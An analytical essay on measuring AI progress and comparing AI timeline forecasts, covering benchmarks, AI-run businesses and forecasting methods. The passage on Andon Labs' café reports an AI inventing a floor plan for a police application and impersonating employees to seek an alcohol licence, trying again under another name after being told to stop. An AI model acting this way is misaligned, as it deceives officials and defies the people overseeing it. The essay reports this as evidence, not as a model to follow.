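Part of the gap between the two benchmarks comes from how they are scored. A model can win a comparison on GDPval with a flawed answer, as long as the human answer is worse. To complete an AA-Briefcase task, it has to get everything right. If a task had 20 independent requirements and a model met each of them 84% of the time, it would meet all 20 only 3% of the time. A 3% score could therefore come from a model that does most of a month's work well, or from one that consistently fails at some essential part of it. These possibilities lead to very different forecasts. Wiblin does say that the models handle many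 specific parts well.

Andon Labs avoids some of these scoring problems by putting AI in charge of real businesses, including a café in Stockholm. The AI manages two baristas over Slack. It arranged the electricity and broadband and applied to the police for permission to seat customers outdoors, but it made up the floor plan in that application. To seek an alcohol licence, it impersonated an Andon Labs employee, and after being told to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. It ordered 120 eggs for a café that can't cook them, and on some days it missed the deadline for ordering food.

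The café started with $18,000 in the bank and had $2,000 two months later, after selling about $10,400 of coffee and pastries. If the sales revenue went into the same account, the café spent more than $2.50 for every dollar it earned. A shop that Claude runs in San Francisco went from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Wiblin thinks Claude handles the shop's daily operations decently but does almost no long-term strategic planning.

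Losing money doesn't show that AI is worse than a person at running a café. Cafés are a competitive business, and Wiblin believes that most new ones fail within a few years under human owners too. Andon Labs has no comparison with a person who starts the same café with the same money. A simulation called Vending-Bench 2 comes closer to such a comparison. A model gets $500 and a vending machine and tries to make as much money as possible. A year ago models finished with about $1,000, and now they finish with about $10,000. The benchmark's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000.

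At that rate of growth, models would pass the human figure in less than a year. But the rate may not hold, and the game rewards some strange behaviour, such as talking suppliers into almost giving their stock away. Some recent models have done worse because their developers trained them to behave more ethically.

Jobs such as managing a café look easy next to the FrontierMath problems that AI models have solved. A café manager may never have written a proof, but she notices that the kitchen has no stove before she orders eggs. The order in which AI learns tasks seems to depend less on how clever a person has to be to do them than on whether they have a clear goal and quick feedback.

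### When longer tasks are barely harder

Mertens and colleagues found a much smoother pattern in ordinary office work than the contrast between theorems and cafés might suggest. AI did not master one kind of work completely before it started on the next. They wrote 12,078 realistic examples of 6,648 tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupational tasks. Five models from a pool of 41 attempted each example. Workers with relevant experience then rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager could use the answer without edits.

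Models succeeded by this standard 60% of the time, and their success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that took people ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues analysed the data behind METR's time horizons in the same way and found a slope four times as steep. On that slope, a tenfold increase in task length would cut a 60% success rate to about 34%.

The study compares the steep pattern to a crashing wave and the flat one to a rising tide. With a crashing wave, AI goes quickly from failing at nearly all tasks of a certain length to succeeding at nearly all of them. With a rising tide, success improves gradually on short and long tasks together. Newer models in the study did improve by about the same amount at every length.

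The study's figures also give a rough estimate of how much later models reach the same success rate on some tasks than on others. The best models' odds of success rose by about 43% a year. In mid 2024 their success rate was about 57% on tasks of median length and 44% on the longest ones, which take a person about five days. At that pace, models reach any given success rate on the longest tasks about 1.4 years after they reach it on the median ones. Across all the models, success ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair (counting only the parts of that work that involve text), a gap equivalent to a little over two years of progress.

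If all human work were like this, AI would master the last task fairly soon after the average one. In the earlier example with 1,000 tasks, the dates had a standard deviation of three years, and AI mastered the last task 5.9 years after mastering 90% of them. That gap is proportional to the standard deviation. If the tasks in the study differed only in length, the standard deviation would be a little over half a year and the gap would be about 1.1 years.

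A flat curve means a longer wait for high reliability. At the observed pace, going from 90% to 99% success on the same tasks takes almost seven years. Mertens and colleagues expect near-perfect success at the quality of an average worker by about 2035, and they consider even that optimistic because computing power may not keep growing as fast. For tasks of this kind, the time between reaching an average threshold and reaching a hardest-task milestone depends mostly on how reliable AI has to be before a task counts as done.

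(Someone who looked only at time horizons would get the opposite impression. The length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months in this study, which is faster than METR's recent figures. But when the curve is nearly flat, a tiny improvement is enough to double that length, so Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates.)

The study can't rule out a long tail, however, because its design left out the tasks most likely to be in one. The researchers first had an AI model screen the catalogue for tasks on which AI could save at least 10% of the time. They then put all the necessary information into the prompt and asked for answers of at most 700 words. They acknowledge that this excludes work that involves opening and editing files, using other software or dealing repeatedly with other people. Much of running a café is work of this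 kind. Supplying the information may also have made long tasks unusually easy, since a person might spend most of a five-day task finding it.

The flat curve is another reason for caution. If length hardly affects whether AI succeeds, something else must explain why it failed at 40% of the examples. The study doesn't identify that factor, which could vary far more between tasks than length does. The narrow gaps are therefore good evidence that AI won't be stuck on a task merely because it is long or belongs to a particular profession, but weak evidence about when AI will learn the last task.

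### Erdil's objection to ranking by resemblance

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that forecasters have repeatedly and wrongly assumed that the next tasks AI learns will look like the ones it already does. He therefore objects to ranking the remaining tasks on the assumption that AI will learn clean, checkable ones first and messy ones last.

In 2013 Frey and Osborne estimated how easily computers could take over different jobs, and expected them to do well wherever a programmer could write down rules for every contingency. Deep learning then produced systems that did many things nobody could write rules for. Later, when most successful systems made predictions from labelled data, an influential book described AI as cheap prediction, but models that generate text and images soon made this description look too narrow. Erdil also reproduces a 2016 table by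 Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics. A forecaster who ranked tasks by how closely they resembled its entries would have had no reason to expect AI to learn mathematics before it learned to organise a party.

Erdil recommends judging how intrinsically difficult a task is for AI by how much training data exists, how hard feedback is to get, and how efficient the human brain is at the task. Evolution had a very long time to improve how animals see and move but hardly any to improve how people do science. He therefore expects AI to catch up with people in scientific reasoning before perception and movement, even though most people find science much harder. This idea, known as Moravec's paradox, predicts that ranking tasks by how hard people find them will often give nearly the reverse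 of the order in which AI learns them.

The mathematical results since then fit his view, but they are a weak test of it because models were already improving fast at mathematics when he wrote in March 2025. A forecaster who simply extended the trend would have been right too. It is also unclear from his criteria how early AI should learn to run a business. Few people leave a complete record of how they ran a shop, and the results of a decision may take months to appear, which suggests that AI will learn it late. But people didn't evolve to manage stock, so they may not be especially efficient at it, which suggests the opposite. To rank tasks by these criteria, a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each one, and there is little evidence for any particular weighting.

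His objection still undermines the inference from "AI is bad at this today" to "AI will learn this last". He accepts that extending a trend often works better for tasks that AI already does with some minimal competence, and reserves his method for tasks that AI can't do at all or does very poorly. Running a café has arguably just become a task of the first kind. The café opens and sells coffee, which earlier agents could hardly have managed because they lost track of what they were doing within a project. Wiblin describes the change on messy tasks as one from catastrophic failure to mere failure. But forecasters can't yet extend a trend for such businesses, because they have only a few months of results from one café and one shop.

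### The missing comparison

Nobody knows whether AI is improving faster on clean tasks or on messy ones. Wiblin considers this one of the most important open questions for predicting when AI will have large effects on society. If the gap between the two is closing, AI may learn the messy tasks within a few years of learning to prove theorems, but if it is widening, AI could transform mathematics and programming while still being decades away from learning the last task.

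Progress on clean and messy tasks is hard to compare, partly because the two have no common unit. Wiblin points out that it's unclear what it would mean for a model to get 20% better at clean tasks but only 10% better at messy ones. Vending-Bench 2 measures performance in dollars, GDPval counts preferences, and FrontierMath counts correct answers.

Time could serve as the common unit. Researchers could prepare a clean and a messy version of one job, such as ordering stock for a café. In the clean version, a model would get the menu, the current stock and a sales forecast, and write tomorrow's order. In the messy version, it would handle all the ordering for three months and find out for itself what it needed to know. Experienced managers would set the standard by doing both versions under the same conditions. The researchers would then give both versions to each new generation of models and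 record when a model first met the standard on each. If a model released in March managed the clean version and no model managed the messy one until December, the lag would be nine months.

One such pair would show little, but a series of progressively harder pairs, from ordering stock to running a chain of cafés, would show whether the lag was growing. If the lag stayed near nine months, a forecaster could take her date for the clean version of the hardest job and add nine months. If it doubled with each step, from nine months to eighteen and then to three years, even a perfect forecast of benchmark progress would barely narrow down the date of the last task.

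## How to compare forecasts that have different targets

In July 2026 Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, had a median date of October 2032 for the first "general" AI system. Cotra's median for parity in AI production is close to that, in mid 2032, but it is for a much harder milestone. Metaculus will count an AI as general once it passes four tests, and the only physical one is to assemble a model car from instructions. Cotra's milestone needs AIs that could run mines, chip factories and power plants better without people than people could without AIs. Anyone who expects that by mid 2032 should expect an AI to assemble the model car well before then. Cotra must therefore expect robots to improve much faster than the typical Metaculus forecaster expects.

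Similar dates can hide a disagreement, and very different dates can come from people who agree. A comparison that avoids both mistakes takes five steps:

1. Write out both targets in full, including how well the AI has to do the work and at what cost.
2. Check whether reaching one target implies having reached the other.
3. Check that both forecasts assume the same things about the rest of the world and draw on the same evidence.
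4. Convert both forecasts to one target, and state the wait between targets that the conversion uses.
5. Call only the remaining difference a disagreement about AI.

### Which target has to come first

If AI can't reach one target without also reaching an easier one, the harder target can't come first. A forecaster who gives the harder target a 50% chance by 2030 must give the easier one at least a 50% chance by then. This lets us draw conclusions from two people's dates without knowing how much time will pass between their targets.

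Suppose Ann forecasts a harder target than Bob does. If her date is later than his, the difference in targets might explain the whole gap. If her date is earlier, they disagree by at least the gap between their dates, because her date for Bob's target would be no later than her date for her own.

The check often fails because neither target implies the other. Metaculus also has a question on "weakly general" AI, whose median forecast in July 2026 was August 2028. That system has to chat well enough to pass for a person, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics in a college entrance exam, and learn to explore the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The "general" system has to pass for a person for two hours with judges who are trying to expose it, assemble the model car, answer expert questions in many subjects, and solve programming problems from job interviews. It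 doesn't have to play the video game, so the criteria don't guarantee that the weakly general system will come first, though most people would expect it to.

Fixed criteria like these are most useful for comparing forecasts of the same event over time. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that Lifland's median for weakly general AI was 2041 when he answered the Metaculus question in 2020. The Metaculus median is now about 13 years earlier than his was, and a change of target can't explain the difference. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts on such questions have moved much earlier even where the criteria include robotics.

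### Conditions that move a date

Two people who agree completely about the technology may still give different dates because they make different assumptions about everything else.

Some forecasts are about what AI could do, and others are about what people have shown it doing or use it for. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for example, can arrive even if nobody uses the machines. A Metaculus question resolves only when there is evidence that a system passes the tests, so a capable system might exist for months before anyone runs them.

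Cost limits also affect forecast dates. When Greenblatt estimated time horizons on easily checked software tasks for Redwood Research, he assumed the AI's budget was about what a person would cost for the same work. Suppose a system can do a job but costs ten times as much as a person. If its cost halves every six months, it will take about 20 months to match the person's cost. A forecast that ignores cost will therefore give a date about 20 months earlier than one that requires the AI to be as cheap as a person.

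A forecaster may also assume that no catastrophe happens before the milestone. This makes her median earlier, as does assuming that AGI arrives before a cut-off year such as 2100, because both assumptions leave out futures in which the milestone comes very late or never.

It also matters whether a date is a model's output or the forecaster's overall view. In January 2026, Lifland put Automated Coder about 1.5 years later than his model's estimate, to allow for mistakes in the model. He put top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) about 1.5 years earlier than the model's estimate, because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and the wider economy. The gap between his own two medians was therefore about three years shorter than the gap between the model's. Taking one date from each source would give a gap that matches neither his view nor the model's output.

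A forecaster's overall view may include other people's opinions. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months for coding uplift, but Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought progress was slower. In his simple forecast, the longer doubling time moves Automated Coder from about 15 months away to about 21. If the three forecasters' dates look similar, that is partly because Kokotajlo had already moved towards the other two.

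### As fast as technically feasible

The most important condition in 2026 was whether anyone would deliberately slow AI down. In August Lifland and colleagues admitted they hadn't been clear about this. Their supporting documents implied that their forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about slowdowns, and some were explicitly assuming there would be none. Their forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

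OpenAI paused some of its training that same summer and again in September, so this is no longer a safe assumption about the real world. It's still sensible for a forecast, because a government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what will happen if it doesn't. But readers who want to know when the milestone will actually arrive have to add their own estimate of the delay.

A difference in conditions could explain at least one apparent disagreement between forecasts. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Zvi says he disagrees and puts the chance somewhat below 50%. Suppose their forecast is 55%, and he sees a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay the milestone past 2027. He could then agree with them completely about the technology and still forecast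 44% (80% of 55%). He says that collective action to limit AI progress would lengthen timelines, but he doesn't say whether his figure already accounts for it.

### Why medians can't be subtracted

Converting a forecast from one target to another requires an estimate of the time between them. Subtracting one median from the other can overstate that time. Greenblatt's medians for AI research parity and TED-AI were 3.5 years apart, but his median estimate of the time between the two was 1.75 years.

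A variation on the earlier two-stage example shows what makes this error larger or smaller. Suppose parity is equally likely to arrive after 2, 4 or 12 years, and the wait from parity to TED-AI is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9 years, regardless of when parity arrives. The table shows the total years to TED-AI in each of the nine equally likely cases.

| | Wait of 1 year | Wait of 2 years | Wait of 9 years |
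|---|---|---|---|
| Parity after 2 years | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Parity after 4 years | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Parity after 12 years | 13 | 14 | 21 |

The median for parity is 4 years and the median for TED-AI is 11. These medians are 7 years apart, but the median wait from parity to TED-AI is only 2 years. The two figures differ because one slow stage is enough to make TED-AI late.

Greenblatt also thinks the wait between parity and TED-AI would be shorter if parity came early, for example in mid 2028, because whatever made AI research go so well would probably continue. In the example, suppose parity after 2 years was always followed by a wait of 1 year, parity after 4 years by a wait of 2, and parity after 12 years by a wait of 9. TED-AI would then take 3, 6 or 21 years, with a median of 6. Subtracting the median time to parity, 4 years, would give the correct median wait of 2 years.

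Subtracting one median from another is less misleading if an early arrival of parity tends to be followed by a short wait. But that link also makes any single figure for the wait less useful, because the wait would be 1 year if parity came early and 9 years if it came late. Greenblatt's figure of 1.75 years excludes cases where parity comes in 2035 or later, which probably include many of the longest waits. His median wait over all cases is presumably longer, though he says it is still well below the difference between his medians.

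Adding a typical wait to a median causes the opposite error. In April 2025, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, and he added a year to get a median for TED-AI. If a year was his median wait, the resulting date was probably too early.

Brendan Halstead, who also forecasts for the AI Futures Project, avoids both errors by adjusting whole simulated futures. In each run of the project's model, he caps the wait from Automated Coder to TED-AI at two, five or ten years, or leaves it uncapped, with equal probability. The cap accounts for automated hardware research, which the model leaves out. In a quarter of the runs, he also sets a minimum wait of six months, in case research has bottlenecks that nobody has thought of. He then reads the distribution of dates for TED-AI from the adjusted runs. Forecasters without a model can publish their median wait between milestones alongside their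 dates, as Greenblatt did.

### Comparing the forecasts of 2026

The table lists the most recent forecasts for each target, plus some older ones that help explain the differences. Greenblatt's TED-AI date comes from adding the 3.5-year difference to his parity date.

| Forecaster | When | Target | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
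| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 |
| Cotra | early 2026 | Parity in AI research | early 2030 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid 2030 |
| Greenblatt | spring 2026 | Parity in AI research | early 2031 |
| Cotra | early 2026 | Parity in AI production | mid 2032 |
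| Metaculus | July 2026 | "General" AI | October 2032 |
| Greenblatt | spring 2026 | TED-AI | about mid 2034 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |

In April, Kokotajlo's date for Automated Coder was more than a year and a half before Cotra's date for AI research parity. The difference in targets could explain the whole gap, because Automated Coder covers only software engineering and is therefore easier to reach. Lifland's date for Automated Coder was a few months after Cotra's date for AI research parity. Since his milestone was the easier one, he must have expected slower progress than she did, and their dates for the same milestone would have been further apart than those few months.

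A superhuman AI researcher is at least as demanding a milestone as research parity. If a company would rather have only its AIs than the best human team in the world without AI, it would surely also rather keep its AIs than its own staff. Yet in August, Kokotajlo gave the superhuman AI researcher an earlier date than either Cotra or Greenblatt gave parity. The difference in targets can't explain that, so he disagreed with Cotra by at least a year and with Greenblatt by at least two. Different assumptions about policy explain little of the gap with Greenblatt, because Greenblatt mostly ignores aggressive attempts to slow AI down. Kokotajlo did have a few more months of evidence.

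The November forecast widens the gap with Cotra to more than two years, but some of that gap may not be disagreement. The AI Futures Project changed its dates because of what METR found at Anthropic, which Cotra and Greenblatt couldn't have known about when they made the forecasts in the table. They may have since moved their dates by just as much.

The AI Impacts date for HLMI is about eight years later than Greenblatt's date for TED-AI, but this is weak evidence that researchers expect slow progress. Unlike TED-AI, HLMI requires AI to do physical work, and to do every task more cheaply than people. The researchers also answered in 2024, before the coding agents that led Greenblatt to change his mind. Any of these differences could account for years of the gap. We would need Greenblatt's own date for HLMI to know whether he disagrees with the respondents.

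The comparison also shows why it can be meaningless to say that one person has shorter timelines than another. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's April update, one commenter first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. After checking his numbers, he found that he was close to Lifland on both milestones but expected Automated Coder sooner and TED-AI later than Lifland did. He therefore expected a longer wait between the two milestones, which can't be seen by comparing their forecasts for only one of them.

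Some disagreements remain after every step. Even if Naam and the AI Futures Project agreed on a target and assumed that nobody slows AI down, they would still expect very different dates. Naam thinks the project relies on benchmarks that greatly overstate the length of tasks AI can complete in real research, and that the overstatement is growing. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

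### The four-year delay in the newspapers

Press coverage of the AI 2027 scenario is a well-documented example of a faulty comparison. Around the start of 2026, after the AI Futures Project released its new forecasting model, several news outlets reported that Kokotajlo, the scenario's best-known author, had pushed back his prediction. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* put autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence closer to 2034.

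One reader of the AI Futures Project concluded that its date for an automated coder had moved from 2027 to 2031, and thought a four-year delay was so drastic that it damaged the forecasters' credibility. Kokotajlo pointed out to another reader, who had asked about the project's scenario and its predictions for January 2027, that the forecasters' medians were already later than 2027 when they published the scenario.

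In January the project published its clarification, which identifies three mistakes in articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror. Some implied that the forecasters had been confident about 2027. Several compared the forecasters' 2025 estimate of the most likely year with a median, or with the new model's output when every setting had its median value. (Because of skew, that output can differ a lot from the median of many simulations.) They also attributed the date on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the site used Lifland's settings by default.

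The next table compares median forecasts by the same person for roughly the same milestone, TED-AI. If a forecast gives a year but no month, the table uses the middle of that year, as the project does.

| | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years later |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years later |

Kokotajlo and Lifland had both moved their forecasts substantially later, so the newspapers were right about the direction. But Kokotajlo had moved his by much less than four years, and Lifland, whom the headlines didn't mention, had moved his further.

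On AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the forecasters wrote the scenario because they knew of no good ones that followed events all the way through. Such a scenario has to give each event a particular date, which most readers will take as the forecast. Kokotajlo's median was still 2027 when they began the first draft in early 2024, but he had moved it to 2028 by the time they published. The project concedes that it didn't display its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. It has since added a paragraph on uncertainty to the scenario and changed the website's default settings.

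Even articles that included a correction sometimes got it wrong. The Independent quoted Kokotajlo's statement that "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published". eWeek referred to the same post but reported that he had called 2027 a central estimate. Kokotajlo had considered 2027 the most likely year, but his central estimate was 2028.

The project's own history of its forecasts needs similar care. It plots Kokotajlo's median date for AGI from 2018 onwards, but he was not answering the same question throughout. The 2030 estimate from late 2020 was for a point of no return, and the 2027 estimate from late 2023 was for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs. TED-AI became the standard only later. The clarification gives the source of each figure, so readers can trace these changes, but the line on the chart does not show them.

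### When the measure changes

Forecasters can also lose track of a target when the test used to measure it changes. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones from public records but concluded that the records couldn't support his planned analysis. He then audited the evidence available in August 2026 on 62 AI systems.

Seven of those systems had results on both versions of METR's time horizon. Costa compared these results on a logarithmic scale and got a slope of 1.206, so one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A doubling time of 5.5 months on the old version would become about 4.6 months on the new one without any change in the models.

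In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the AI Futures Project listed the faster trend on METR's new version among its reasons. By Costa's estimate, the change of version could account for more than half of that cut. But his estimate uses only seven systems, so the 95% confidence interval for the slope is wide, from 1.02 to 1.39. The change of version alone could therefore have shortened the doubling time to anywhere from 5.4 months, which would explain almost none of the cut, to 4.0 months, which would explain all of it. He estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference between versions would take about 31 systems.

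The new version may well be the better measure, since it includes more long tasks. But a forecaster who switches to it also has to convert the time horizon she requires to the new version's scale. Reaching the converted horizon takes 1.2 times as many doublings, but each doubling takes proportionally less time, so the date stays the same.

Costa also found that only 7 of the 62 systems had both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Developers of closed models often don't disclose compute, and none of the 35 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had a METR time horizon. Outsiders therefore have very few cases with which to check the link between time horizons and effective compute that forecasting models like the AI Futures Project's use. Measuring time horizons for some of the open-weight models would help immediately, because all 35 already have compute estimates,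 but they may not follow the same pattern as the best closed models.

METR's time horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 measurements that Costa counted. By a standard index of concentration, that is equivalent to having fewer than two equally large sources. When several forecasters rely on METR's measurements, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because an error in METR's tasks would affect them all.

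These figures describe a sample Costa chose for his own analysis, not all AI research, and the audit is a single-author preprint. Still, his main recommendation is easy to follow and fits the comparison procedure well. A forecaster should state the exact target, the test version, the model and its budget, the data that connect the predictor to the target, and how far the sources depend on each other. She should also decide in advance how she will score the forecast.

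### One date or several?

Many of these problems would be smaller if forecasters gave dates for a sequence of milestones. Two people could then compare their dates for the milestones they share, and see whether they disagree about when acceleration begins or about what follows it. Early milestones would also let readers test a forecast before the important milestone arrives. The reader who complained about the four-year delay suggested small, testable predictions under each forecaster's name. In his Redwood Research essay on Anthropic's prediction, Greenblatt likewise wished that Anthropic had made intermediate predictions.

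An obvious objection to giving many dates is that they are harder to act on than one. A minister who asks how long the country has to prepare can't do much with eleven median dates. The January misreading supports this objection. The AI Futures Project had published two people's forecasts for several milestones, with three kinds of summary and separate figures for models and overall views, and journalists picked numbers that didn't belong together. A long list also makes it easier for a forecaster to point to her successes later and forget the rest, unless she says in advance which predictions matter most.

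A single date is easy to act on only if everyone needs to prepare for the same event. Sarma and colleagues suggest that safety measures should respond to what AI can do, while policies for workers can wait for changes in employment and productivity. A safety regulator might therefore follow forecasts of AI research parity, while an employment ministry follows forecasts of office job automation. Each would have one main date and perhaps one earlier milestone as a warning.

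The warning has to be precise, though. Sarma and colleagues propose that planners should reconsider long timelines once AI can complete several-week software projects on its own. Greenblatt's agents soon did months of work on large software projects, but those projects were unusually easy to check and the code was poor. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether this triggered the warning. If the warning had specified the kind of project and the quality required, they would at least know whether to reconsider.

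Even a forecast for a single decision should give a range of dates. Zvi argues that a plan should neither assume the crucial events will come after 2027 nor fail if they do. A planner given only one date, such as 2027 or 2031, is likely to make one of these mistakes. One milestone with two dates would be more useful, such as the years by which the forecaster gives it a 10% and a 50% chance. The forecaster can put the other milestones in a table for readers who want to check the forecast's reasoning.
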